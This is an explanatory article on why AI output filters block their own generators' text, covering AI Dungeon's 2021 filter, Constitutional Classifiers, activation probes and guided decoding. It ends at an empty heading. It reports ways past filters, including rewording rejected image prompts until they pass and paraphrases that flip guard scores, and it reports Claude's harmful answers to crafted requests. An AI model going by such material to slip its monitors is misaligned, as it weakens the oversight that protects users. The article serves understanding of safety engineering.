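# Output classifiers on generative AI: why models keep tripping their own filters, and whether steering or training works better

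## How an output filter and the model beneath it come to disagree

An output classifier, or output filter, is a model that scores the text or images produced by another model, the generator, and blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Many AI products pair the two. *Redeploying Fable 5*, a post by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes classifiers as "smaller automated AI systems" that check what users ask of a model and what it produces. Because the generator and classifier were trained on different data, often under different rules, the generator regularly produces things that its own product's filter rejects. When this mismatch occurs, a user who asked for nothing improper gets an error message, a reply that disappears partway through, or an answer from a weaker model.

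### AI Dungeon in 2021

An early public case came from AI Dungeon, a text adventure that Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched in December 2019. The player types an action and a language model writes what happens next, with no fixed plot or ending. Harris (2020) interviewed the game's creator, Nick Walton, in *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2*. The game first ran on GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released openly, and its story text came from Choose Your Story, a website of user-written interactive fiction. In July 2020 Latitude added a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's much stronger commercial model. According to AI Dungeon's announcement, the company fine-tuned this version (trained it further) on data from the game.

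OpenAI made most of its customers run its content filters, but not Latitude, the maker of AI Dungeon, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). In April 2021, a new OpenAI monitoring system showed that some players were getting the game to write sexual stories about children, and OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude switched on a test filter on 26 April without telling its players, as Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reported, and explained it in a blog post the next day. Meanwhile, players were getting a new error message that read "The AI doesn't know what to say."

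The filter made many mistakes. Players told Wired that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning. According to Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player posted a screenshot of a flagged story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle. In another of that player's stories, the filter stopped a mother from hugging her kids goodbye before work. Walton conceded that these flags were errors. Other players posted screenshots of text that the filter should have caught but missed. Such complaints overstate how often a filter fails, because players don't post screenshots of uneventful sessions. A later test by the entertainment site Screen Rant found that false flags seemed to be the exception.

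Latitude later admitted in *OpenAI and Filters* that players had found unsafe material in AI Dungeon's fine-tuning data, and that OpenAI's base model had learned from unsafe material too. As a result, the game wrote forbidden passages into people's stories. The first version of the filter banned accounts automatically, so some players lost theirs "for content they didn't write". Latitude removed the material and trained a new model.

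### One request from start to finish

Most products use roughly the same arrangement. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes one version in detail, for the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells through its Azure cloud service.

The user's request goes first to an input classifier, a separate model that scores it. Microsoft's classifiers cover four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and grade each text as safe, low, medium or high. The filtering threshold is adjustable, and Microsoft's *Default safety policies* set it at medium for both requests and replies. A request that crosses the threshold returns an error.

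If the request passes, the generator either answers or declines, and declining is called a refusal. If the generator was willing to answer but a classifier stopped or removed the answer, that is a block. Users often can't tell a refusal from a block, so AI Dungeon's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* gives players the rule of thumb that a popup comes from the filter, while a line in the story like "I'm sorry, but I can't continue" comes from the model. The difference matters because loosening the filter does nothing about a refusal.

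The output classifier then scores the reply. If the product waits for the complete text, a blocked reply normally comes back empty, with a code that marks it as filtered. If the product shows text as the generator writes it, a streaming classifier scores the reply in segments, and the user sees the reply stop partway through when the classifier flags it. In Microsoft's system, the reply goes out unfiltered if the filter is down or too slow.

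When a filter blocks a request, the product can use a fallback, sending the request to another, usually less capable, model. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* records an early example in AI Dungeon, where from August 2021 requests that tripped OpenAI's filter went to Latitude's own, slower models instead of stopping the game. Claude Fable 5 does something similar on a larger scale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported at its launch that the model passes certain cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests to a weaker Claude model.

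The generator picks its words partly at random, so the same request can pass once and fail the next time. Microsoft's documentation describes a case in which a developer asks for several replies to one prompt and gets one back while the filter removes another. For a given request, the generator's pass probability, Z, is the chance that the classifier accepts a single sample. AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?* explains that the game now makes use of this variation by generating several candidate replies and delivering one that passes. With n independent samples, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − Z)ⁿ. For three samples, that chance is 97% at Z = 0.7, where the player notices nothing, and 14% at Z = 0.05.

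### Where the mismatch comes from

A low Z can have three quite different causes, and AI Dungeon suffered from all of them.

A generator and its classifier can disagree because they follow different rules. Latitude, the company behind AI Dungeon, allowed fantasy violence and sex between adults. OpenAI's ready-made filters did not, which is why Latitude rushed out its own filter. A player who had exploited a security flaw to download stories told Wired that 31 percent of a sample of 188,000 contained words suggesting explicit sex. A filter can apply its own policy perfectly and still block all of those stories. A difference in threshold alone can also cause disagreement. AI Dungeon later sent its model's output to an outside company, Hive, for a safety score, and it lets each player choose between Safe, Moderate and Mature. The same paragraph can fail on one setting and pass on another without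 any change in either model.

Another cause is that the classifier must score text unlike the labelled examples it learned from. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) acknowledges that its own guard model, a classifier that checks a language model's text for safety, inherits the "coverage, label noise, and policy assumptions" of its training data. Accuracy can fall sharply outside that coverage. In *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), an entry to a research competition, a multilingual safety classifier scored 0.834 on validation data that resembled its training set and 0.448 on the competition's test data. Long documents and many-turn conversations are also difficult, and the probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, struggled with both.

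Even rephrasing a sentence can change how a filter classifies it. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open guard models on pairs of sentences with the same meaning. One model gave the polite refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave another polite refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", a score of 0.41, which is under the 0.5 cutoff and therefore unsafe. Presumably the word "unsafe" lowered the second score.

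To measure how common this is, Pinneri and Louizos took answers that a guard model had scored as confidently safe, had a language model reword them, and counted the answers with at least one rewording that the guard scored as unsafe. With plain paraphrases, the share was 0.25% for the larger version of Llama Guard 3 and 0.06% for the larger version of Granite Guardian. With rewordings into Shakespearean English, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk, it rose to 6.5% and 18.9%. The chance that any single reply flips is lower, since one unsafe score among several rewordings was enough to count. Still, pirate talk and mock-Shakespeare are ordinary output for a fantasy game. Pinneri and Louizos propose retraining the guard on paraphrases, which cut the average flip rate on plain rewordings by 45% and 67% for these two models. But with the unusual styles, retraining raised the share of confidently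 safe answers that flipped to 10.0% and 26.9%.

Latitude's 2021 filter probably failed in a cruder way. Techdirt calls it a blocklist, and a list of words can't distinguish a laptop's age from a child's. An older word filter in the same game, the optional "safe mode", had the opposite problem of letting erotic writing through. Some players told Wired that it improved the writing, because the suggestions that passed the filter used more euphemism.

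A generator and a filter can disagree even when the same company owns both. In an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Weird safety system catch when generating image*, a game developer describes using a GPT model to summarize each scene and sending the summary to OpenAI's image model. One summary described a Hall of Clockwork Wonders, with automatons, a flying machine and a steam-powered elevator. The image system rejected it as text that might not be allowed. The developer set up a loop that sends any rejected description back to GPT for rephrasing, which worked "after a few tries, most of the time". Nobody in the thread established the cause. One reply blamed the length of the prompt, and another pointed out that the limit was higher than that reply had assumed. Rephrasing may have worked because a classifier was reacting to the wording, or because the new versions were short enough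 to fit a length limit.

The last and simplest cause is that the generator sometimes writes what the rules forbid, and the filter is right to flag it. To a user who didn't ask for such content, this looks the same as a false alarm. The reporter for Utah Business turned safe mode off, began a story as a princess rescuing her kingdom, and saw it quickly become "extremely graphic". Players of the 2019 version complained to Wired that an attempt to mount a dragon for travel had turned sexual.

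### Why generators drift

Drift is a generator's movement toward flagged content that nobody requested. It has at least three sources, and they reinforce one another.

The disagreement starts with the training data. GPT-2 learned by predicting the next word across 40 gigabytes of text, and its successors learned from far more, so a language model reproduces the patterns in its sources. If a certain kind of scene in amateur fiction tends to lead to sex, so does the model's most likely continuation of that scene. Walton contrasted this with ordinary game design, where the programmer begins with nothing and adds each possibility. With a language model, Walton told Utah Business, "you start out with everything possible" and have to work out the constraints. AI Dungeon's fine-tuning strengthened the tendency toward such content, but general-purpose models also reproduced unwanted material from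 their sources. When researchers prompted five of them with text from the web, all five produced toxic continuations.

A generator also conditions each new passage on the whole story so far, including the parts it wrote, so one lurid paragraph makes the next more likely. The clearest evidence comes from an arithmetic task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then named a word each turn and asked for the running total. They rewrote the conversation history so that it contained a chosen share of wrong totals. The more wrong totals the history held, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and larger models were affected too. Accuracy fell somewhat over a long conversation even when the history had no errors, but the planted errors lowered it more.

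Applying this finding about wrong sums to unwanted sex scenes is an inference, but a reasonable one, because the explanation that Sinha and colleagues suggest is general: training rewards a model for continuing its context in the most likely way, and a context full of errors makes more errors likely. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that safe replies became rarer as conversations lengthened, though its simulated users were pushing for harm throughout. In the arithmetic task, however, earlier errors did not make later ones more likely in models that reason at length before they answer. If that holds for prose, this part of drift should be weaker in today's reasoning models than it was in AI Dungeon.

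Random sampling can also send a story in an unlikely direction. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and then draws one at random, and a setting called temperature controls how far the draw departs from the most likely word. Latitude could not simply lower the temperature because, as Walton told Harris, GPT-2 repeated itself badly at low settings. An unlikely word therefore turns up now and then and becomes part of the context for the rest of the story.

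### How many flags, and how many of them are right

The flag rate is the share of items on which a classifier fires, rightly or wrongly. The items may be requests, replies or whole sessions, and a figure means little until one knows which. For replies, three quantities fix it. Let π be the share of replies that are actually bad, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of bad replies that the classifier catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of good replies that it flags by mistake. Then

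flag rate = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR.

The two columns differ only in the generator. Both are based on a million replies and a good classifier, with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%.

| | π = 0.1% | π = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Bad replies flagged | 950 | 19,000 |
| Good replies flagged | 4,995 | 4,900 |
| All flags | 5,945 | 23,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | about 80% |
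| Bad replies missed | 50 | 1,000 |

With the cleaner generator, five in six flags are false alarms, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one good reply in 200. Good replies so outnumber bad ones that even this small error rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. When more than about one reply in 190 is bad, most flags are correct.

The arithmetic also shows whether to improve the filter or the generator. At π = 0.1%, halving the false positive rate removes 42% of all flags, while halving the number of bad replies removes 8%, so the product needs a better filter. At π = 2%, halving the false positive rate removes 10% of the flags, while halving the number of bad replies removes 40%, so the product needs a better generator. Even a perfect filter would interrupt users 20,000 times in a million replies at that rate.

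Each cause of mismatch changes different terms in the formula. Drift raises π. Unfamiliar text raises FPR and usually lowers TPR, so the figures a vendor measured on its own test set may not hold for another company's generator. A difference in rules changes the meaning of "bad", which changes every number in the table. For example, a love scene that OpenAI's filter correctly stopped under OpenAI's policy in 2021 was a false alarm under Latitude's.

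π also depends heavily on what people ask for, which makes published block rates easy to misread. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a full stack for pictures: a check on the request, a monitor on whatever enters the image model, and the same monitor on the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the stack on prompts written to provoke violations. For the main model, the stack blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts and 10.4% ended in a safe image. For hate the figures were nearly the reverse, 11.9% blocked and 87.7% safe. OpenAI warns that the test does not reflect how often such prompts arise in real use, so neither figure is a flag rate that an ordinary user would meet.

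Even a filter that rarely misjudges a single reply is fairly likely to make a mistake over a long session. Suppose a generator never writes anything bad and its filter wrongly flags 0.5% of replies, independently each time. Over a session of 100 replies, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. The chance rises with the length of the session, and AI Dungeon stories could run to hundreds of turns.

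Developers can reduce the mismatch in three ways. They can leave the generator as it is and build a separate filter that makes fewer mistakes on the generator's actual output. They can use guided decoding, which steers the generator while it writes by using a classifier's score to change which words or pixels come next, without changing the generator's weights. Or they can use training-time alignment, which changes the weights so that the generator produces acceptable output unaided.

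## The case for a separate filter

A separate filter lets a company change what its product blocks without retraining the generator, perhaps within days. The company can test the filter by itself on a fixed set of texts, and anyone can read the rules behind it. A model trained only to judge should also catch some of the generator's mistakes. An output filter checks the text the generator wrote, so it doesn't have to predict that text from the request, as an input filter does. Anthropic has described two generations of such a filter in detail, and its figures support some of these arguments better than others.

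### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of filters that stop Claude from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. The work starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that sort content into harmful and harmless. For example, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not, according to Anthropic's post about the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The version with the fewest false alarms covered only chemical weapons. Its harmless list included soap-making and school chemistry, but also counterfeiting money and other crimes, because the filter was meant to ignore every other subject.

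The researchers then used a "helpful-only" language model, one trained to answer anything, to turn the rules into training data. It wrote requests in every category and both harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers removed any refusals, translated and paraphrased the examples to produce more, and added harmless text collected from contractors. Including the harmless rules improved the classifiers' detection of harmful content by over 40%, probably because the classifiers could then tell ordinary chemistry from forbidden chemistry.

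The researchers used this data to train two classifiers, both starting from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model. The input classifier classifies the whole request once. The streaming output classifier estimates, after each token (a word or piece of a word), the probability that the complete answer will be harmful.

Training has to allow for the fact that a stopped answer can't resume. Let pₜ be the classifier's estimate after token t, and mₜ the highest estimate so far. What decides the user's experience is mₜ, since one high score ends the answer whatever the later scores would have been. But training on mₜ from the beginning is unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then contributes to learning. So the researchers trained on a mixture,

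(1 − ω) · pₜ + ω · mₜ,

and raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

### What the 0.38% figure counts

Sharma and colleagues tested the chemical-weapons version on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, compared with the same model without them. Anthropic notes that this increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

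Later summaries describe the number differently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the second generation, calls it a refusal rate and lists it alongside the new system's 0.05%. Anthropic's accompanying post, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, correctly calls it an increase, but then describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from it. The two figures are hard to compare because the first measures extra refusals per conversation in a small sample, while the second measures the share of queries that the filter itself refused. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the first-generation design on production traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop to 0.05% about a third.

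Differences in thresholds and rules explain much of the variation between such figures. An early prototype that put security first refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version that still covered the full range of weapons had a false positive rate of about 1.74%, and a version limited to chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. For the chemical weapons version, Sharma and colleagues searched for the thresholds that caught the most harmful content within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was an increase of at most 0.5 points on multi-turn chats from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat.

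A low flag rate on ordinary chats therefore depends partly on where the threshold is set. Any classifier can reach 0.1% if its threshold is high enough, so the better one is whichever catches more harmful content at that rate. False alarms are also more common on some topics than others, which an average over all traffic doesn't show. The chemical-weapons version wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which is written at graduate level. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of detection, so Sharma and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as classifiers improve.

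### The second generation

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question. A classifier that sees only the answer can't distinguish "Leave it overnight, then strain it" as advice about cold-brew coffee from the same words about something that could be dangerous. The change required no new training method, since the researchers simply had the existing input classifier keep reading as the answer appeared. But the exchange classifier was larger than the old output classifier, so compute rose by half.

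A two-stage classifier reduces the cost of filtering. A small classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one, which makes the decision. A false alarm in the first stage uses some computing time, but the user never notices it, so the small classifier can be inexpensive and prone to false alarms. It costs about a third as much to run as the large one. For every unit spent on the first stage, running the large classifier on 10% of traffic therefore costs about 0.3 units, so the first stage accounts for about 77% of the total cost.

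The production system replaces that small classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Since the generator has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

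A probe that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. During training the researchers therefore averaged its scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16,

where a score above zero means "more likely harmful than not". If one token scores +8 and the 15 before it score −2, the average is about −1.4 and the answer continues. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number. The training also puts most weight on the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. A confident false alarm is thus costly, while the probe can call the innocent opening of a harmful answer innocent without much penalty.

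The probe alone caught almost as much harmful content as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. When the probe's score is high, the production system therefore runs the Haiku classifier too and combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Cunningham and colleagues tested this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 in a shadow run, where the filter scored live traffic without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5,500 of every 100,000 queries and the full system would have refused about 50, so about 99% of the probe's alarms would not have led to a refusal.

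| System | Compute for filtering (first-generation design = 100%) | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation design: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system: probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The 3.5% figure is a share of the first-generation filters' cost, not the generator's. Anthropic puts the production system's cost at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

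Most of the drop in false alarms came with the exchange classifier, which refused about half as many queries as the older design. The cause is uncertain because the two systems guarded different Claude models and one used a larger classifier. The later steps mostly saved money, and the production system refuses slightly more queries than the single exchange classifier did. Testers who tried to break the systems (red-teaming) found serious failures less often in the newer ones.

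*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a similar design from Google DeepMind for detecting cyberattack requests. A probe scores each request. Requests below a lower threshold pass, those above an upper threshold count as harmful, and a language model judges the rest. When about 8% of requests went to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the error bars are wide. It could also make fewer errors than the language model at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The probes check only requests, so these results support the claim that two-stage filtering is cheap but don't show how useful it is to check the answer as well.

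### Judging the answer instead of the question

An input filter blocks a dangerous-looking request even when the generator would have handled it well. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) presents OutGuard, a filter meant to avoid this in models that read images as well as text. OutGuard reads the generator's activations and predicts whether the answer will be unsafe. Li and Zhan labeled the training data by having five language models vote on whether each of the generator's answers was safe, so a harmful request that led to a refusal or a warning counted as safe. They trained one small classifier per layer of the generator, kept those that did well on validation data, and combined their predictions by majority vote.

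Li and Zhan compared OutGuard with several existing filters. One of these, LoD, also uses activations but was trained to classify requests. They retrained a copy of it on their own labels. Another, ProGuard, checks the finished answer. The table gives results for two generators, LLaVA 1.6 and Qwen 3.5.

| Filter | Safe answers blocked (LLaVA / Qwen) | Unsafe answers missed (LLaVA / Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
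| LoD | 62.5% / 63.9% | 0.3% / 0% |
| LoD, retrained on answer labels | 11.2% / 13.0% | 9.5% / 0.3% |
| ProGuard | 64.8% / 68.6% | 18.7% / 19.6% |
| OutGuard | 7.5% / 6.3% | 5.5% / 1.2% |

Most of the gain came from the labels. Retraining LoD removed about 50 of its 60-odd percentage points of false positives, and OutGuard's more elaborate design removed a few more. Access to the answer was clearly not enough by itself, since ProGuard had it and still blocked about two-thirds of safe answers.

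The size of the gain also depends on what counts as a false alarm. Of the 1,347 safe answers in Li and Zhan's data, only 500 responded to harmless requests. The other 847 were refusals or warnings given in reply to harmful ones. A flawless input filter would stop all 847 harmful requests and so be counted as blocking 63% of safe answers, almost exactly LoD's score. A user whose harmful request is blocked instead of refused loses very little, though one who would have received a useful warning loses a bit more.

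XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as where to find a murder of crows, is a fairer test of what ordinary users lose. OutGuard had the lowest over-refusal rate of any filter tested, but its rate was still 58% with LLaVA and 63% with Qwen. On other unfamiliar data, it blocked 21% and 26% of safe answers. So judging answers removes the blocks that input filters make by design, but unfamiliar text still causes many false alarms.

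### How separate the filter really is

Sharma and colleagues provide the best evidence that a filter doesn't share all the generator's failures. In automated tests with requests written to get past Claude's training, Claude alone gave a harmful answer 86% of the time. Adding classifiers reduced that to under 5%, so the filters stopped about 95% of the failures that Claude's training had let through.

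This happened even though the filters and the generator were all Claude models. It may have helped that the researchers started their classifiers from the base version of Haiku, which had learned to predict text but not to be an assistant. Classifiers that started from the finished assistant did worse, probably because the assistant had already learned a different idea of harm. For instance, it might treat all talk of explosives as harmful when the rules covered only chemical weapons.

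The independence may not last. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared many language models and found that their mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. It also found that a language model acting as a judge favors models similar to itself. It did not study safety filters, but a filter built from a strong language model could plausibly have the same weakness.

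An independent filter also has a drawback for users. A filter that often disagrees with the generator catches more of its mistakes, but its false alarms also fall on different requests from the generator's own needless refusals, so more harmless requests are stopped in total. Claude refused 3.6% of harmless chemistry conversations from WildChat, and Sharma and colleagues' classifiers blocked another 3.4% that Claude did not refuse, so users were stopped about twice as often as with Claude alone.

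Probes make the separation harder to defend, because they read the generator's own activations. The probe in the second-generation experiments even learned from labels made by a classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4, the model it was guarding. Yet Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier therefore caught more than combining two separate classifiers. This is good evidence that a probe adds something to other filters, but it doesn't show that the probe is independent of the generator.

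Unlike a separate filter, a probe may need repair when the generator changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, froze them, then altered the models and measured the probes' AUC, the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. Quantization, which compresses the model's numbers to save memory, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for private information degraded most, and probes that tell unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe degraded least. The information was usually still present in the activations but had moved. Duan repaired the probes without new labels by mapping the new activations back onto the old ones, which worked in all 111 cases that needed it.

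A probe can start to flag far more prompts even when its AUC stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the underlying models. In a first group of nine tests, the false positive rate at least doubled in eight. In a second group of nine, it at least doubled in two and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC hardly changed. AUC measures only how well the scores rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, so it stays the same if an update raises every score by the same amount, even though many more harmless prompts then cross the fixed threshold. A company that checked only AUC would miss this increase in false alarms.

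The company can also correct the false positive rate easily by rescoring the same set of harmless prompts after each update and moving the threshold until the filter flags 1% of them. This brought the rate back to its target in all nine tests of the first group.

A probe has its own weights, rules and threshold, so the company can retrain it without changing the generator. But the company needs to recheck the probe with every new version of the generator. Duan points out that a filter that reads only text is easier to reuse with a new model, though the new model may write text unlike the filter's training data. Companies may still reasonably accept the extra checks. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports preliminary tests in which probes did better than much larger language models used as separate monitors, although those models hadn't been fine-tuned for the task.

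### How fast a filter can change

A company can move a filter's threshold at once, but changing the filter's rules takes longer. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. According to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), its staff then spent "several weeks" rewriting the rules with advice from experts, producing new training data, retraining the classifier and checking that it still caught dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests, the new filter cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

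A careful revision took weeks, but it required no change to the generator. Anthropic had deliberately drawn the first boundary very wide, so part of the 85% improvement came from its decision to allow more rather than from a more accurate classifier.

Testing the filter separately has generally worked well. The shadow run, for example, measured the flag rate on real traffic before the filter blocked any users. But a filter can pass its own tests and still fail in the product. During the first generation's trials, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that companies must test the system end to end.

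Even a perfect filter has to interrupt the user whenever the generator writes something bad, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest guided decoding as a further step.

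## The case for steering the model as it writes

An output filter can only accept or reject what the generator has already written. Guided decoding uses the classifier while the generator is still writing. If this worked perfectly, users would never see a block, and every answer would be one the generator might have written without guidance.

### What steering aims for

This goal has an exact form. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the generator answers request x with text y, and let 1[accepted] be 1 if the classifier accepts y and 0 if it doesn't. The ideal product draws its answers from the restricted distribution

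p*(y|x) = p(y|x) · 1[accepted] / Z,

where Z is the pass probability. The formula removes the rejected answers and multiplies the probability of every other answer by the same factor, 1/Z. If one acceptable story was twice as likely as another, it still is. A generator that answered every request with "Hello" would also pass its filter every time, but it would be nowhere near p*.

A product can sample from p* without steering by drawing answers until the classifier accepts one. The chance that the first k − 1 answers are rejected and the next is a particular acceptable answer y is (1 − Z)ᵏ⁻¹ · p(y|x). Summing over k gives p(y|x)/Z, which is the target probability. This takes 1/Z draws on average, whereas a product that draws only one answer blocks it with probability 1 − Z.

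Resampling adds little compute when the pass probability Z is high, about 1% at Z = 0.99. But hard requests account for most of the compute. If half of all requests have Z = 0.99 and half have Z = 0.05, the average request takes 10.5 tries, even though the average pass probability is 52%. At Z = 0 the loop never ends, so a product has to cap the number of tries.

Safety is another reason to cap the number of tries. Suppose a request produces a bad answer 90% of the time, and the classifier catches 95% of bad answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of good ones. With one try, the user gets a bad answer 4.5% of the time and usually gets a block. With three tries, the user gets a bad answer 12% of the time. With unlimited tries, the user always gets an answer, and it is bad 31% of the time. Exact steering would give the same result, because p* excludes only what the classifier rejects and so still includes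 the bad answers it misses. When Z is very low, a block or a refusal is often the better outcome.

A common variant is best-of-n, which draws n complete answers and delivers the one with the highest score. It uses a predictable amount of compute, but it does not sample from p*, because it takes the top-scoring answer even when the first draft was acceptable. It also favors answers that the classifier scores too highly. Like resampling, it can't show any text until at least one answer is complete, which is a long wait for an essay.

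### Steering one word at a time

To show text as it appears, the product has to choose each token well the first time. Suppose the generator has written an opening, s. Let V(s) be the chance that the classifier would accept the finished answer if the generator simply carried on from there. Before the first word, V equals Z. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability for the next token, t, is

p*(t|s) = p(t|s) · V(s + t) / V(s).

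This method multiplies the generator's probability for each token by V, the chance that an answer continuing from that token will pass. It then divides by the V for the text before that token, so the probabilities add up to 1. Over a whole answer, the V in each numerator cancels the V in the next denominator. This leaves the first V, called Z, in the denominator and the last V in the numerator, which is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Choosing every token this way therefore produces exactly p*, the generator's distribution restricted to accepted answers.

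V is hard to find. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, estimated it with a small classifier called a future discriminator. They labeled complete texts by whether each had the desired property, cut each text at every possible point, and trained the classifier to predict the label from the text before the cut. Anthropic's first streaming classifier already produces a score of this kind, but Anthropic used it only to stop answers.

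Yang and Klein tested their method on poetry, where a program can check success. They gave GPT-2 the first line of the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The model had to supply a second line in iambic pentameter that rhymed and ended a sentence. Without steering, it never succeeded. A version fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21% of the time, and the steered version succeeded 44% of the time. In one couplet, the second line had to rhyme with "fear". Seven syllables into the ten-syllable line, the steered model could have written "clear", which rhymes but would have come too early. It wrote "pretty clear" instead. A classifier that judged only the text so far would have had no basis for scoring "pretty" higher.

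The steered lines were less fluent. Their perplexity, which is higher when another language model gives a text lower probability, averaged 71, compared with 56 for the fine-tuned model and 44 for the original. Some of this is unavoidable. Few of the lines that are likely under GPT-2 also scan and rhyme, so even perfect sampling from p* would yield unusual ones. Perplexity is also a rough guide to quality here, because Shakespeare's lines scored 334.

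### A worked example

Suppose a player asks for a scene and the generator has two ways to open it. It chooses opening A with probability 0.6, and the classifier accepts 90% of the scenes that follow. It chooses opening B with probability 0.4, and the classifier accepts only 25% of those. Then

Z = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.54 + 0.10 = 0.64.

The filter blocks a single try 36% of the time, so resampling until one passes takes 1/0.64, or about 1.56, tries on average. Exact steering picks A with probability 0.54/0.64, or about 84%. It still picks B 16% of the time, because some scenes that open with B pass the filter.

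A cruder method bans only the final words that would get the scene rejected. This also prevents every block, but the generator picks A or B long before the ban affects the output, so A stays at 60%.

| Method | Scene opens with A | Scene opens with B | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filtered try | 54% | 10% | 36% |
| Resampling or exact steering | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| Banning flagged final words | 60% | 40% | 0% |

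Exact steering makes every acceptable scene 1.56 times as likely as before. The ban makes acceptable A scenes 1.1 times as likely and acceptable B scenes four times as likely. The player therefore gets too many scenes that build toward unacceptable content and avoid it only at the last moment.

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* that even a perfect checker can cause this distortion if it reports only whether a fragment could still end acceptably. Take strings of three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and forbid only 111. The other seven strings should each come up one time in seven. But the checker changes nothing until the generator has written 11, when it forces the next digit to be 0. So 110 comes up a quarter of the time and each of the other six an eighth. Such a checker would also pass Opening B, since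 it can end well, whereas a future discriminator would score it at 25%.

A generator that avoids only immediate violations can sometimes get stuck partway through a sentence. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that no word may be longer than five characters. The generator can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" but can't finish the word "mortgage" without breaking the rule.

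All of this assumes the classifier's judgments are correct. If its flags on opening B are false alarms, exact steering still cuts B from 40% to 16%. Steering by OpenAI's stricter filters in 2021 would have spared AI Dungeon's players the error messages, but it would also have given them fewer love scenes without explanation. The disagreement over the rules would have remained even though the flag rate fell.

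### Reducing the cost

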